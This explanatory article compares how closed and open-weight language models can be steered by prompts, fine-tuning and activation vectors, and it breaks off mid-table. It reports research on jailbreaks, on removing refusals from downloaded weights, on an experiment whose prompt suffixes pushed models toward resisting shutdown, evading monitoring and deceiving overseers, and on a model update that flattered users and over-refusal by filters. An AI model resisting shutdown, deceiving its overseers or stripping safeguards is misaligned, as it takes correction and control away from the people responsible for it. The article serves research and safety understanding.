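# Steering Closed and Open AI Models, and Using One Model Against Another

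## What open, closed and steerable mean

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves, such as its tone, the subjects it will discuss, the requests it turns down and the way it goes about a task. How much anyone can steer a model depends partly on how its developer released it. A closed, or proprietary, model stays on its provider's computers, and everyone else uses it through an app or a programming interface (API). The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi.

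People who compare open and closed models often ask which is easier to steer. A related question is whether someone can use one model to find a proprietary model's weak points, get past its safeguards, or copy its abilities by training on its answers (distillation). The answers to both questions depend on what "open" and "steer" mean, and writers use these words in several senses.

### Weights and where they run

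A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The weights are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. In the main phase of training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Later phases adjust the same weights further, until the model follows instructions and refuses certain requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts weights at the centre of the debate on openness because they capture what the model has learned. The same set of weights holds both the model's knowledge of French grammar and its trained habit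 of refusing, so someone who can edit the weights can in principle change either.

A user of a hosted model sends text to the provider and receives an answer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as the whole hidden procedure that produces the answer, which may include pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing. A user who receives a refusal therefore can't tell whether it came from the weights, a filter or a hidden instruction added by the provider. The paper defines an open-weight release as one that supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone with these materials can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token and can inspect or alter the calculation at any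 step.

A developer can make a closed model open but cannot reverse the change. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November, so one of the best-known "open" models was closed to everyone outside the company for some weeks.

### Open-weight and open-source

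The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share for any purpose. To meet this definition, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. News coverage often uses "open source" more loosely, for any downloadable model.

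Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data information the definition requires. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) counts a model as open source if its data and code are released along with its weights. Models that qualify include Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

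Open models also differ in what their licences allow. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and resell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. According to Lambert, other developers attach more conditions, such as Kimi K3's requirement for a separate agreement with companies that serve the model to others and have more than $20 million in revenue, and Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama. Courts have tested few of these terms. Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them well, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

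The missing data and code matter a lot for some kinds of research. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone. The data and code matter less for steering a finished model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, requires the weights and some new examples but not the original corpus. Comparisons of how easily people can steer closed and open models therefore mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones.

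### Open weights behind a company's service

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. A business can run the weights on its own machines or pay another company to host them and use the model through an API, much as it would a closed one. For example, benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, include results for Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks and for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, hosted by Together.

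Such a host can place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's messages. It can also filter inputs and outputs, log customers' requests and close accounts. Protections like these, which are built around the model, are called system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, are trained into the weights, so every copy of the model has them until someone removes them.

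An open-weight model can be as restricted as a closed one for customers of a strict host, but they can avoid the host's filter by moving to a more permissive host or downloading the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers cannot apply monitoring, classifiers or user bans to every copy of a model once its weights are public, because these measures require control over access. Testing an open-weight model through a host also tests whatever the host has added to it.

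### Steerability, authorized and unauthorized

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines steerability as how effectively engineering interventions can change an AI system's behaviour. Some interventions, such as fine-tuning, alter the weights during training. Others are made at deployment and change the prompt, the tools the model may use or the monitoring around it.

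*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a narrower definition that is easier to measure. For a model M and an input x, the ordinary answer is M(x). A steering method aimed at a target g, such as a cheerful tone, replaces that answer with I_g(M, x), where I_g is the intervention. Prompting adds a text p_g before the input and leaves the model unchanged, giving M(p_g‖x). Activation steering instead changes the model's internal signals, the intermediate numbers that M computes on the way to an answer. The method succeeds if the new answer expresses g better, remains fluent and still follows the user's instructions, so a model that becomes cheerful but stops answering the question does not count as a success. Access matters because prompting only requires the ability to change x, while activation steering requires control of the machine that runs M.

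Neither definition depends on whether anyone permitted the change. Hoscilowicz therefore distinguishes authorized steerability, the ability of builders and users to reach intended behaviour reliably, from unauthorized steerability, the ability of attackers to bring out behaviour that is off limits. Safety requires high authorized steerability, since an operator has to be able to make a system stop or refuse, while security requires low unauthorized steerability. These goals can conflict because the same responsiveness can serve both kinds of steering. In Hoscilowicz's experiment, a short text appended to the prompt moved open-weight Qwen3 models strongly toward misbehaviour or away from it, depending on the text's wording.

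A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. Researchers usually measure unauthorized steerability by attack success rate, the share of disallowed test requests they get the model to comply with. Red-teaming means attacking a model, with permission, to find and fix weaknesses.

Hoscilowicz's split leaves open who authorizes the steering. For a closed model, the provider's terms settle most cases. The developer of an open-weight model may have given everyone permission in advance. For example, a company that fine-tunes away some of a DeepSeek model's refusals doesn't breach the MIT licence, but doing the same to a closed model would violate many providers' terms. A workable rule is to count steering as authorized when the developer or a legitimate operator permits it. Under that rule, the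 same act can be authorized for one model and unauthorized for another. It also means that a high success rate at removing refusals is worrying when an attacker achieves it, but is ordinary product development when a hospital or security firm does.

### Who can use which lever

Whether open or closed models are easier to steer depends on who is steering, by what means and toward what. A bank that wants an assistant to talk only about bank accounts can write this into a system prompt for either kind of model, and the result will depend on how well the model follows instructions. An outside researcher who wants to alter a model's activations needs an open-weight model or special access.

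A developer can correct a mistake after release more easily with a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading over 3 million times a month.

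A closed model's safeguards can block legitimate users. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used an open model to analyse a hack that OpenAI agents had carried out in July 2026, because the company's questions about the incident set off the security filters of closed models. Steerability also depends on the target, even when the person and the lever stay the same. A customer of a closed model will usually find it easy to get formal prose and hard to get help breaking into a network, though both requests go through the same prompt box to the same weights.

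The table shows who can use each steering method. "Business customer" means a company that builds a product on the model or, for open-weight models, one that runs its own copy. "User" means a person who uses that product and has not downloaded the model. An attacker uses any available access, which for an open-weight model includes downloading the weights. When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the "closed" rows roughly describe its customers' access, with the host in place of the developer.

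| Lever | Release | Developer | Business customer | User | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the provider's monitoring |
| | Open-weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unobserved on own copy |
| System prompt | Closed | Yes | Yes, through the API | No | Only with an API account |
| | Open-weight | On its own service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Closed | Yes, and sets the terms | Where the provider offers it | No | Only by passing as a customer |
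| | Open-weight | On its own service | Where a host offers it | No | Possible, rarely needed |
| Own fine-tuning | Closed | Yes | No | No | No, unless the weights leak |
| | Open-weight | Yes, for versions it has yet to release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Activation changes | Closed | Yes | No | No | No, unless the weights leak |
| | Open-weight | On its own copies | Yes | No | Yes |
| External filters | Closed | Yes | Can add its own | No | Has to get past them |
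| | Open-weight | On its own service | Adds or omits them | No | Switches them off |
| Withdrawal or update | Closed | Yes, at any time | No | No | No, and can lose access |
| | Open-weight | Can publish a new version, cannot recall the old | Decides for its own copy | No | Keeps the old copy |

For the user, the two kinds of release hardly differ. Someone typing into a finished product has a prompt box either way, and the product may not reveal which kind of model it uses. Open weights give a business customer control over training, activations and filters, and no provider can change or retire the copy it runs. An attacker who downloads the weights gains the same control. Hoscilowicz concludes that keeping the weights behind an API is currently the only widely deployed way to preserve authorized steering while reducing unauthorized steering, but adds that it does not stop attacks by prompt.

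### How far open-weight models trail

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on an index that combines many benchmarks, by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, had 337, a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes better weights; Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. The comparison also excludes models that laboratories have not released, so the lag behind the real frontier may be longer.

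Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, which doesn't suggest a steadily closing gap. The gap is wider in some fields. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on computer-security tasks. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had broadly held. The gap also varies by task. Mozilla found Kimi K3 ahead in building website interfaces but well behind in professional knowledge work.

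A lag of this size can distort a comparison of steerability. Following a long, complicated system prompt is an ability, so if Claude Fable 5.2 does it better than Amazon's Ergo, the reason may be half a year of general progress rather than the form of release. Size and training method also matter; Hoscilowicz measured quite different responses to the same instructions within a single family of open-weight models. A fairer test compares models with similar scores, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, or runs one open-weight model both through a host's service and from a downloaded copy, so that only the form of access differs.

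## Steering by instructions

Anyone who can prompt a language model, closed or open-weight, can steer it with written instructions. An instruction changes the model's input but not its weights.

### How an instruction takes effect

A model writes an answer y one token at a time. Given a prompt x, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

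The prompt appears in every factor, so it affects the last word of the answer as well as the first. If an operator puts "Answer in French" before a question about the weather, French words become more likely at the first step, and each French word then makes further French more likely.

A base model, which has gone through only the main phase of training, predicts likely text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. It may continue a request with more requests, as if completing a list. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers and reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. Instructions steer a model mainly because of this post-training.

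Post-training also has to teach a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. For example, a bank's system prompt may restrict an assistant to questions about accounts, while a user asks for a poem. The model receives both in one stream of text, with markers showing the source of each part, and has to learn that the bank's rule comes first. Wallace and colleagues formalised this ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. OpenAI ranks system instructions highest, followed by those from developers (the companies that build products on its models), users, and tools (text that a program or web page returns to the model).

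Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) say in *IH-Challenge* that the ranking is hard to teach. A model may break a system rule because it got the ranking wrong or because it was unable to follow the rule at all, and training can teach it to refuse too much as a shortcut. The OpenAI team built a training set to avoid these problems and fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on it. The model's average score for respecting the ranking across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. OpenAI released the training set, so developers of open-weight models can use it too.

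### Shifts in a model's behaviour

One way to measure steerability by prompt is to compare a model's behaviour with and without the instruction. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) do this for personas, such as a conscientious or a careless one. They add statements of principle to the system prompt, for instance that thorough work matters, then show the model other statements and ask whether it would say them.

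The distribution of its answers is the model's profile, p. Let p_k⁺ be the profile after k statements in the positive direction, and let p̃⁺ and p̃⁻ be the profiles of a model that always answers in the positive or the negative direction. The steerability index is then:

γ⁺ = [W(p, p̃⁺) − W(p_k⁺, p̃⁺)] / W(p̃⁺, p̃⁻)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. The numerator is how much closer the model moved to the fully positive profile, and the denominator is the distance between the two extremes. A matching index, γ⁻, covers the negative direction. Both indices range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model moved in the wrong direction.

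Suppose the answers are yes (1) or no (0), and a model agrees with 60% of conscientious statements before steering. Its distance from the always-yes profile is then 0.40. If five added statements raise agreement to 85%, the distance falls to 0.15 and γ⁺ is 0.25. If five opposite statements lower agreement to 20%, γ⁻ is 0.40. A model that started at 90% could have a γ⁺ of at most 0.10, so a low index may reflect the starting point as much as resistance to steering.

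Miehling and colleagues tested two models each from Meta's Llama, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi families. More statements usually moved a model further, and the more advanced models moved further with fewer statements. Many of the models started away from neutral and moved more easily in one direction than the other. For example, prompts pushed many of them further away from utilitarianism than toward it. Some models did not move in the positive direction at all on certain dimensions. All six models are small by current standards. The method would work through any API that accepts a system prompt, but they tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

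### Distance from the requested goal

The persona index tracks one trait at a time, so it can't show whether a prompt also changed anything else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measures such side effects by asking models to rewrite texts. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text becomes a point in a four-dimensional space. In the paper's illustration, a user wants "Cats are animals" to be harder to read and a little longer, but the model returns a long, chatty sentence.

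If z₀ is the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the model's result, the steering error is the straight-line distance ‖ẑ − z*‖. Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the part that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, ‖z* − z₀‖. It captures doing too much or too little.
- Orthogonality is the part at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the actual change, ‖ẑ − z₀‖. It captures side effects.

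For example, suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality. The user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality, and the model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and orthogonality is 0.2/0.36, or about 0.55.

Chang and colleagues gave 2,048 such requests to six closed OpenAI models and ten open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The best Llama, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a result at random. The longer version of the paper, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), reports 0.429 for GPT-4.1, the lowest of all the models on a single attempt. GPT-4.1's lead of 0.023 over Llama-3.3-70B is small compared with either model's error.

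Side effects were large for both kinds of model. Llama-3.3-70B's median orthogonality was 0.718, meaning that the unrequested part of a typical change was more than two-thirds the size of the whole change. Larger models judged the amount of change better but hardly reduced side effects. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Models tended to make a text more formal when users asked for it to be harder to read. When users asked for changes that went against this tendency, Llama-3.3-70B's error rose from 0.404 to 0.535, and the largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models had the same problem.

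Telling the model not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Letting Llama-3.1-8B try four times and keeping the best attempt helped more, lowering its error to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's error on one attempt. Customers of a closed model can do the same by paying for four answers, if they have a way to score them. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B worked even better. On a simpler task with two dimensions, it cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, although side effects stayed about the same. This training requires the weights or a provider's fine-tuning service.

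### Fit to a community's norms

Some instructions ask for a point of view, which formulas for reading difficulty can't score. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can answer as a member of a particular online community would. It uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as one for parents and one for people who have chosen not to have children. GPT-4o wrote about 5,500 multiple-choice questions from the forums' posts, along with each community's answer. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the community's.

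The table gives the scores, in percent, of all three closed models and five of the ten open-weight ones. "Named" means the prompt named the forum. "Examples" means the prompt included 12 of the forum's typical answers on the topic. The last column is the best of the three steered scores minus the unsteered one.

| Model | Release | Unsteered | Named | Examples | Both | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
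| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 54.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 | +8.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 54.3 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 | +7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 52.9 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 54.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open-weight | 53.2 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 | +11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Open-weight | 49.3 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open-weight | 42.1 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 | −5.5 |
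| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | 31.6 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 | −0.2 |

The best open-weight models scored slightly higher than the best closed ones, but scores varied much more among the open-weight models than between the two groups. Within the Llama and Qwen families, scores mostly rose with size. The two Claude models did best when the prompt only named the forum, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that Claude had already learned a lot about these communities in training.

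DeepSeek-V3 was a strong model for its time, but it scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues suggest that it saw too little English in training, but a fault in the test set-up could also explain the score. Because GPT-4o wrote the answer key, the test may favour models that resemble it, such as GPT-4o mini. The researchers also report 81% for human experts, but the people in their validation study chose between two options instead of four, so the models' shortfall is probably smaller than it looks.

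### Opposite instructions to the same model

Hoscilowicz tested how much a short instruction can increase or reduce a model's misbehaviour. The experiment used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that test whether a model will avoid shutdown, hack, copy itself, evade monitoring, deceive or feign agreement with its overseers. The name comes from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, because those steps help with almost any goal.

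Hoscilowicz added one of two suffixes to each scenario. The first was an instruction to put finishing the task first and to preserve the model's ability to act. The second was an instruction to be open, to comply with human overrides, and not to deceive or resist shutdown. The models were Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, an Instruct version tuned to follow instructions, and a Thinking version trained to reason at length before answering. Each model gave one answer per scenario. The automatic judge, GPT-5.2, labelled each answer as convergent (showing the misbehaviour), not convergent, a safety refusal or nonsense. The steerability gap, Δ, is the percentage of convergent answers under the first suffix minus the percentage under the second, excluding nonsense answers.

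| Qwen3 version | Encouraging suffix (%) | Forbidding suffix (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91 | 23.53 | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 | 69.01 |

For the 30B Instruct model, the gap Δ was 81.69 − 2.82 = 78.87 points. The percentages fit 71 scored answers under each suffix, with 58 convergent under one and 2 under the other. The untuned 30B base model, which has the same size and main training, had a gap of only 34.65 points, so a few sentences had more than twice the effect after post-training. Size had no consistent effect. The larger Instruct model had a wider gap than the smaller one, but the larger Base and Thinking models had narrower gaps.

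Part of the change came from refusals. With the forbidding suffix, the 30B Instruct model refused 19.72% of the scenarios outright instead of doing the task in a better way. The published table omits the results without any suffix, so readers can't tell how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from prohibition.

Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences of a few points, since the test is small, the judge is automatic and the results depend on the exact wording. The difference between 2.82% and 4.23%, for instance, is a single answer. A 79-point gap is far too large to dismiss on those grounds, though it comes from one family of models. The experiment included no closed model, so it can't show that open-weight models respond more strongly to instructions than closed ones do. Hoscilowicz presents the conflict between authorized and unauthorized steering as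 a particular dilemma for open-weight models, but anyone can add a suffix to a closed model's prompt as well.

### Obedience to system prompts in 2026

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, is the most direct comparison of current models. It tests whether a model follows a rule in the system prompt when the user asks for something that breaks it. The rules cover matters such as forbidden words, permitted topics, confidential data and which tools the model can use. Most of the requests are harmless, so the test measures how well models follow the operator's rules more than how well they avoid danger. Across 32 model configurations, closed models followed the system prompt 88.7% of the time on average, and open-weight models 78.6%. The difference was larger, 79.3% to 55.5%, when the conflicting instruction came from a document or web page the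 model was reading for the user.

McCauley and colleagues give detailed results for twelve models. In the table, "overall" covers all the system-prompt tests. The last two columns cover direct requests to break a rule, first with the rule stated plainly and then with an added instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

| Model | Release | Overall (%) | Plain rule (%) | Reinforced rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
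| GPT 5.4 | Closed | 98.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 95.6 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 93.1 | 91.9 | 98.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 92.7 | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 91.3 | 86.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | Closed | 90.8 | 85.2 | 93.3 |
| GLM 5 | Open-weight | 86.3 | 80.1 | 99.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 79.8 | 73.8 | 96.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 77.7 | 60.9 | 85.4 |
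| MiniMax M2.5 | Open-weight | 73.9 | 64.5 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 71.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Open-weight | 60.4 | 33.1 | 70.6 |

The two groups' scores overlap. Gemma 4 31B, which Google released with open weights, did better than five of the six closed models, while Amazon's closed Nova 2 Lite did worse than GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Reinforcing the rule also removed much of the difference between the groups. With the plain rule, the six closed models in the table averaged about 87% and the six open-weight models about 69%. With the reinforced rule, they averaged about 95% and 90%.

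More instructions didn't always help. When McCauley and colleagues also told the models how to word a refusal, DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, because a pass now required keeping the rule and giving the set refusal. Compliance also varied with the type of rule. The 32 models stayed within permitted topics 97.1% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time.

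Closed models had a larger lead when a single prompt contained many nested requirements. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) asked models for documents with separate conditions for the whole document, each section and each item within a section. They counted an answer as correct only if it met every condition. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 53.7% of the 600 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 on 42.8% and Gemini 3 Flash on 33.2%, while the four open-weight models scored between 14.7% and 19.8%. The open-weight models scored 49% to 63% on prompts without nesting, but with three levels of nesting none scored above 4%, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5.5.

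The comparison was uneven, however. Mao and Chen ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort. They ran two of the open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on a single consumer graphics card, compressed to about four bits per weight, which can lower quality. A third, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. These choices may explain some of the gap.

### Openness, ability and post-training

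Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them. If Anthropic released the weights of Claude Opus 4.6, a downloaded copy given the same text as Anthropic's own copy would produce essentially the same probabilities for the next word. Openness can therefore affect how well a model follows instructions only indirectly, through who builds open-weight models, how much they spend and what they train for.

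General ability explains part of the difference. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models as agents on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks, including recent closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With a written protocol, the 11 closed models scored between 0.935 and 0.994 out of 1, and the eight open-weight models, which the researchers ran locally, scored between 0.497 and 0.845. Without the protocol, the closed models lost 0.09 on average and the open-weight models 0.38. The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model nearly doubled, from 0.149 to 0.291. The open-weight models evidently depended more on written steps, many of which the closed models could work out themselves. Every closed model beat every open-weight one in both conditions, but the best open-weight scores came from Qwen 3.5 models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence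 about the largest open-weight models.

Post-training appears to matter at least as much for obedience. Gemma 4 31B has about an eighth as many parameters as Qwen 3 235B but followed system prompts far more often. The Qwen model is older, so some of that difference may reflect a year of general progress. Guo and colleagues raised one closed model's score by 10.0 points through further training, which is about the same as the average gap of 10.1 points that McCauley and colleagues found between closed and open-weight models. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a developer could make up a difference of this size through training, without changing how it releases the model.

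None of these studies compared closed and open-weight models of matched ability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the two benchmarks from July. In the evidence so far, closed models follow complicated or conflicting instructions more reliably on average. For simpler steering, such as rewriting a text or adopting a community's outlook, the best models of each kind were about equal in 2025.

Open weights give an operator more authority over the instructions. A company that runs its own copy writes the highest-ranking instructions and can see all the text that reaches the model. A closed model's customer writes instructions that rank below the provider's rules, which may be hidden. If the provider has trained the model well to respect this ranking, the model should follow those rules over a system prompt that conflicts with them.

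## Steering by changing internal activations

Unlike prompting, activation steering requires control of the machine that runs the model. A prompt changes the model's internal numbers only through its text, while activation steering changes them directly and can work without any added instruction.

### From examples to a vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Many traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible hidden states, so moving the hidden state back or forth along one of these directions makes the text more formal or more casual.

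A common recipe for finding such a direction is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues described in 2024. To steer formality, an engineer would:

1. Collect a few hundred questions, each with a formal and a casual answer that have the same content.
2. Run the model on both answers and record the hidden state at one layer, h⁺ for the formal answer and h⁻ for the casual one.
3. Subtract h⁻ from h⁺ in each pair and average the differences. The average is the steering vector, v.
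4. Add a multiple of v to the hidden state at that layer while the model writes new answers.

In symbols, with N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength. A positive λ makes the text more formal, a negative one makes it more casual, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Any single pair also differs in accidental ways, such as word choice, and averaging over many pairs partly cancels out these differences.

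Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which average (2.0, 1.0) for formal answers and (0.5, 1.2) for casual ones. The steering vector is the difference, (1.5, −0.2). With λ = 2, steering changes a hidden state of (1.0, 0.8) to (4.0, 0.4).

The engineer also has to choose which layer to change, and the best one differs between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched every layer of four open-weight models for the best place to steer seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. The best layers were roughly 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

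### Steerability as a slope

Because λ is a dial, steerability has a natural definition here: how much behaviour changes for each unit of λ. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure it by giving a model two possible answers and taking the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For formality this would be m = logit(formal) − logit(casual). They repeat the measurement at several strengths and fit a straight line:

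m(λ) ≈ m(0) + sλ

The slope s is the steerability. If m is −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 when λ is −1, 0 and 1, then s is 2, and the probability of the formal answer rises from 18% to 62% to 92%. A slope near zero means that the vector has little effect, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite of the intended effect.

Bhattarai and Alhanai measured slopes for six open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. The slope was steeper where the two groups of examples were further apart in the model's activations, which they measured with a signal-to-noise ratio:

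SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The ratio divides the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variation. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true direction of the trait, the ratio closely tracked how well v lined up with that direction. A shallow slope may therefore mean that the examples gave a poor estimate of the direction, and better examples might fix it. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

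Slopes from different models are hard to compare, because the same λ adds a longer vector when v is longer. Raj corrects for this by dividing the length of the added vector, |λ|·‖v‖, by the typical length of the hidden state at that layer. A relative strength of 0.1 then means that the added vector is one-tenth as long as a typical hidden state.

### Tests against plain prompting

Activation steering gives owners of open weights an advantage only where it works better than a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), a large benchmark, compares the two on Google's open-weight Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The task is to work a given concept into answers to unrelated requests. A judge model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. A zero on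 any of them makes the final score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing in the concept if the answer becomes gibberish.

Prompting beat every other method. The table gives the scores that *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports for steering at layer 20. The sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks hidden states into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights.

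| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Vector trained on example answers (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The mean-difference vector was much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. Methods of this kind ranked first on a separate test of whether a text contains a given concept. Access to activations may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model than for steering it.

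The low score for sparse autoencoders is partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help select and label features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, though LoRA had scored below prompting.

SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, helps explain when vectors fall behind. It sets targets at three levels of detail: a general quality, such as enthusiasm; a way of expressing it, such as a celebratory tone; and particular wording, such as the word "hooray". The researchers tested three open-weight models with 24 targets per level, covering personality, sentiment and language features. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 on meeting the target, following the request and fluency, and the researchers again took the harmonic mean.

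The table gives averages over the three subject areas. The prompts included three examples. RePS is a vector that the researchers trained on pairs of matching and non-matching answers.

| Model | Method | General quality | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
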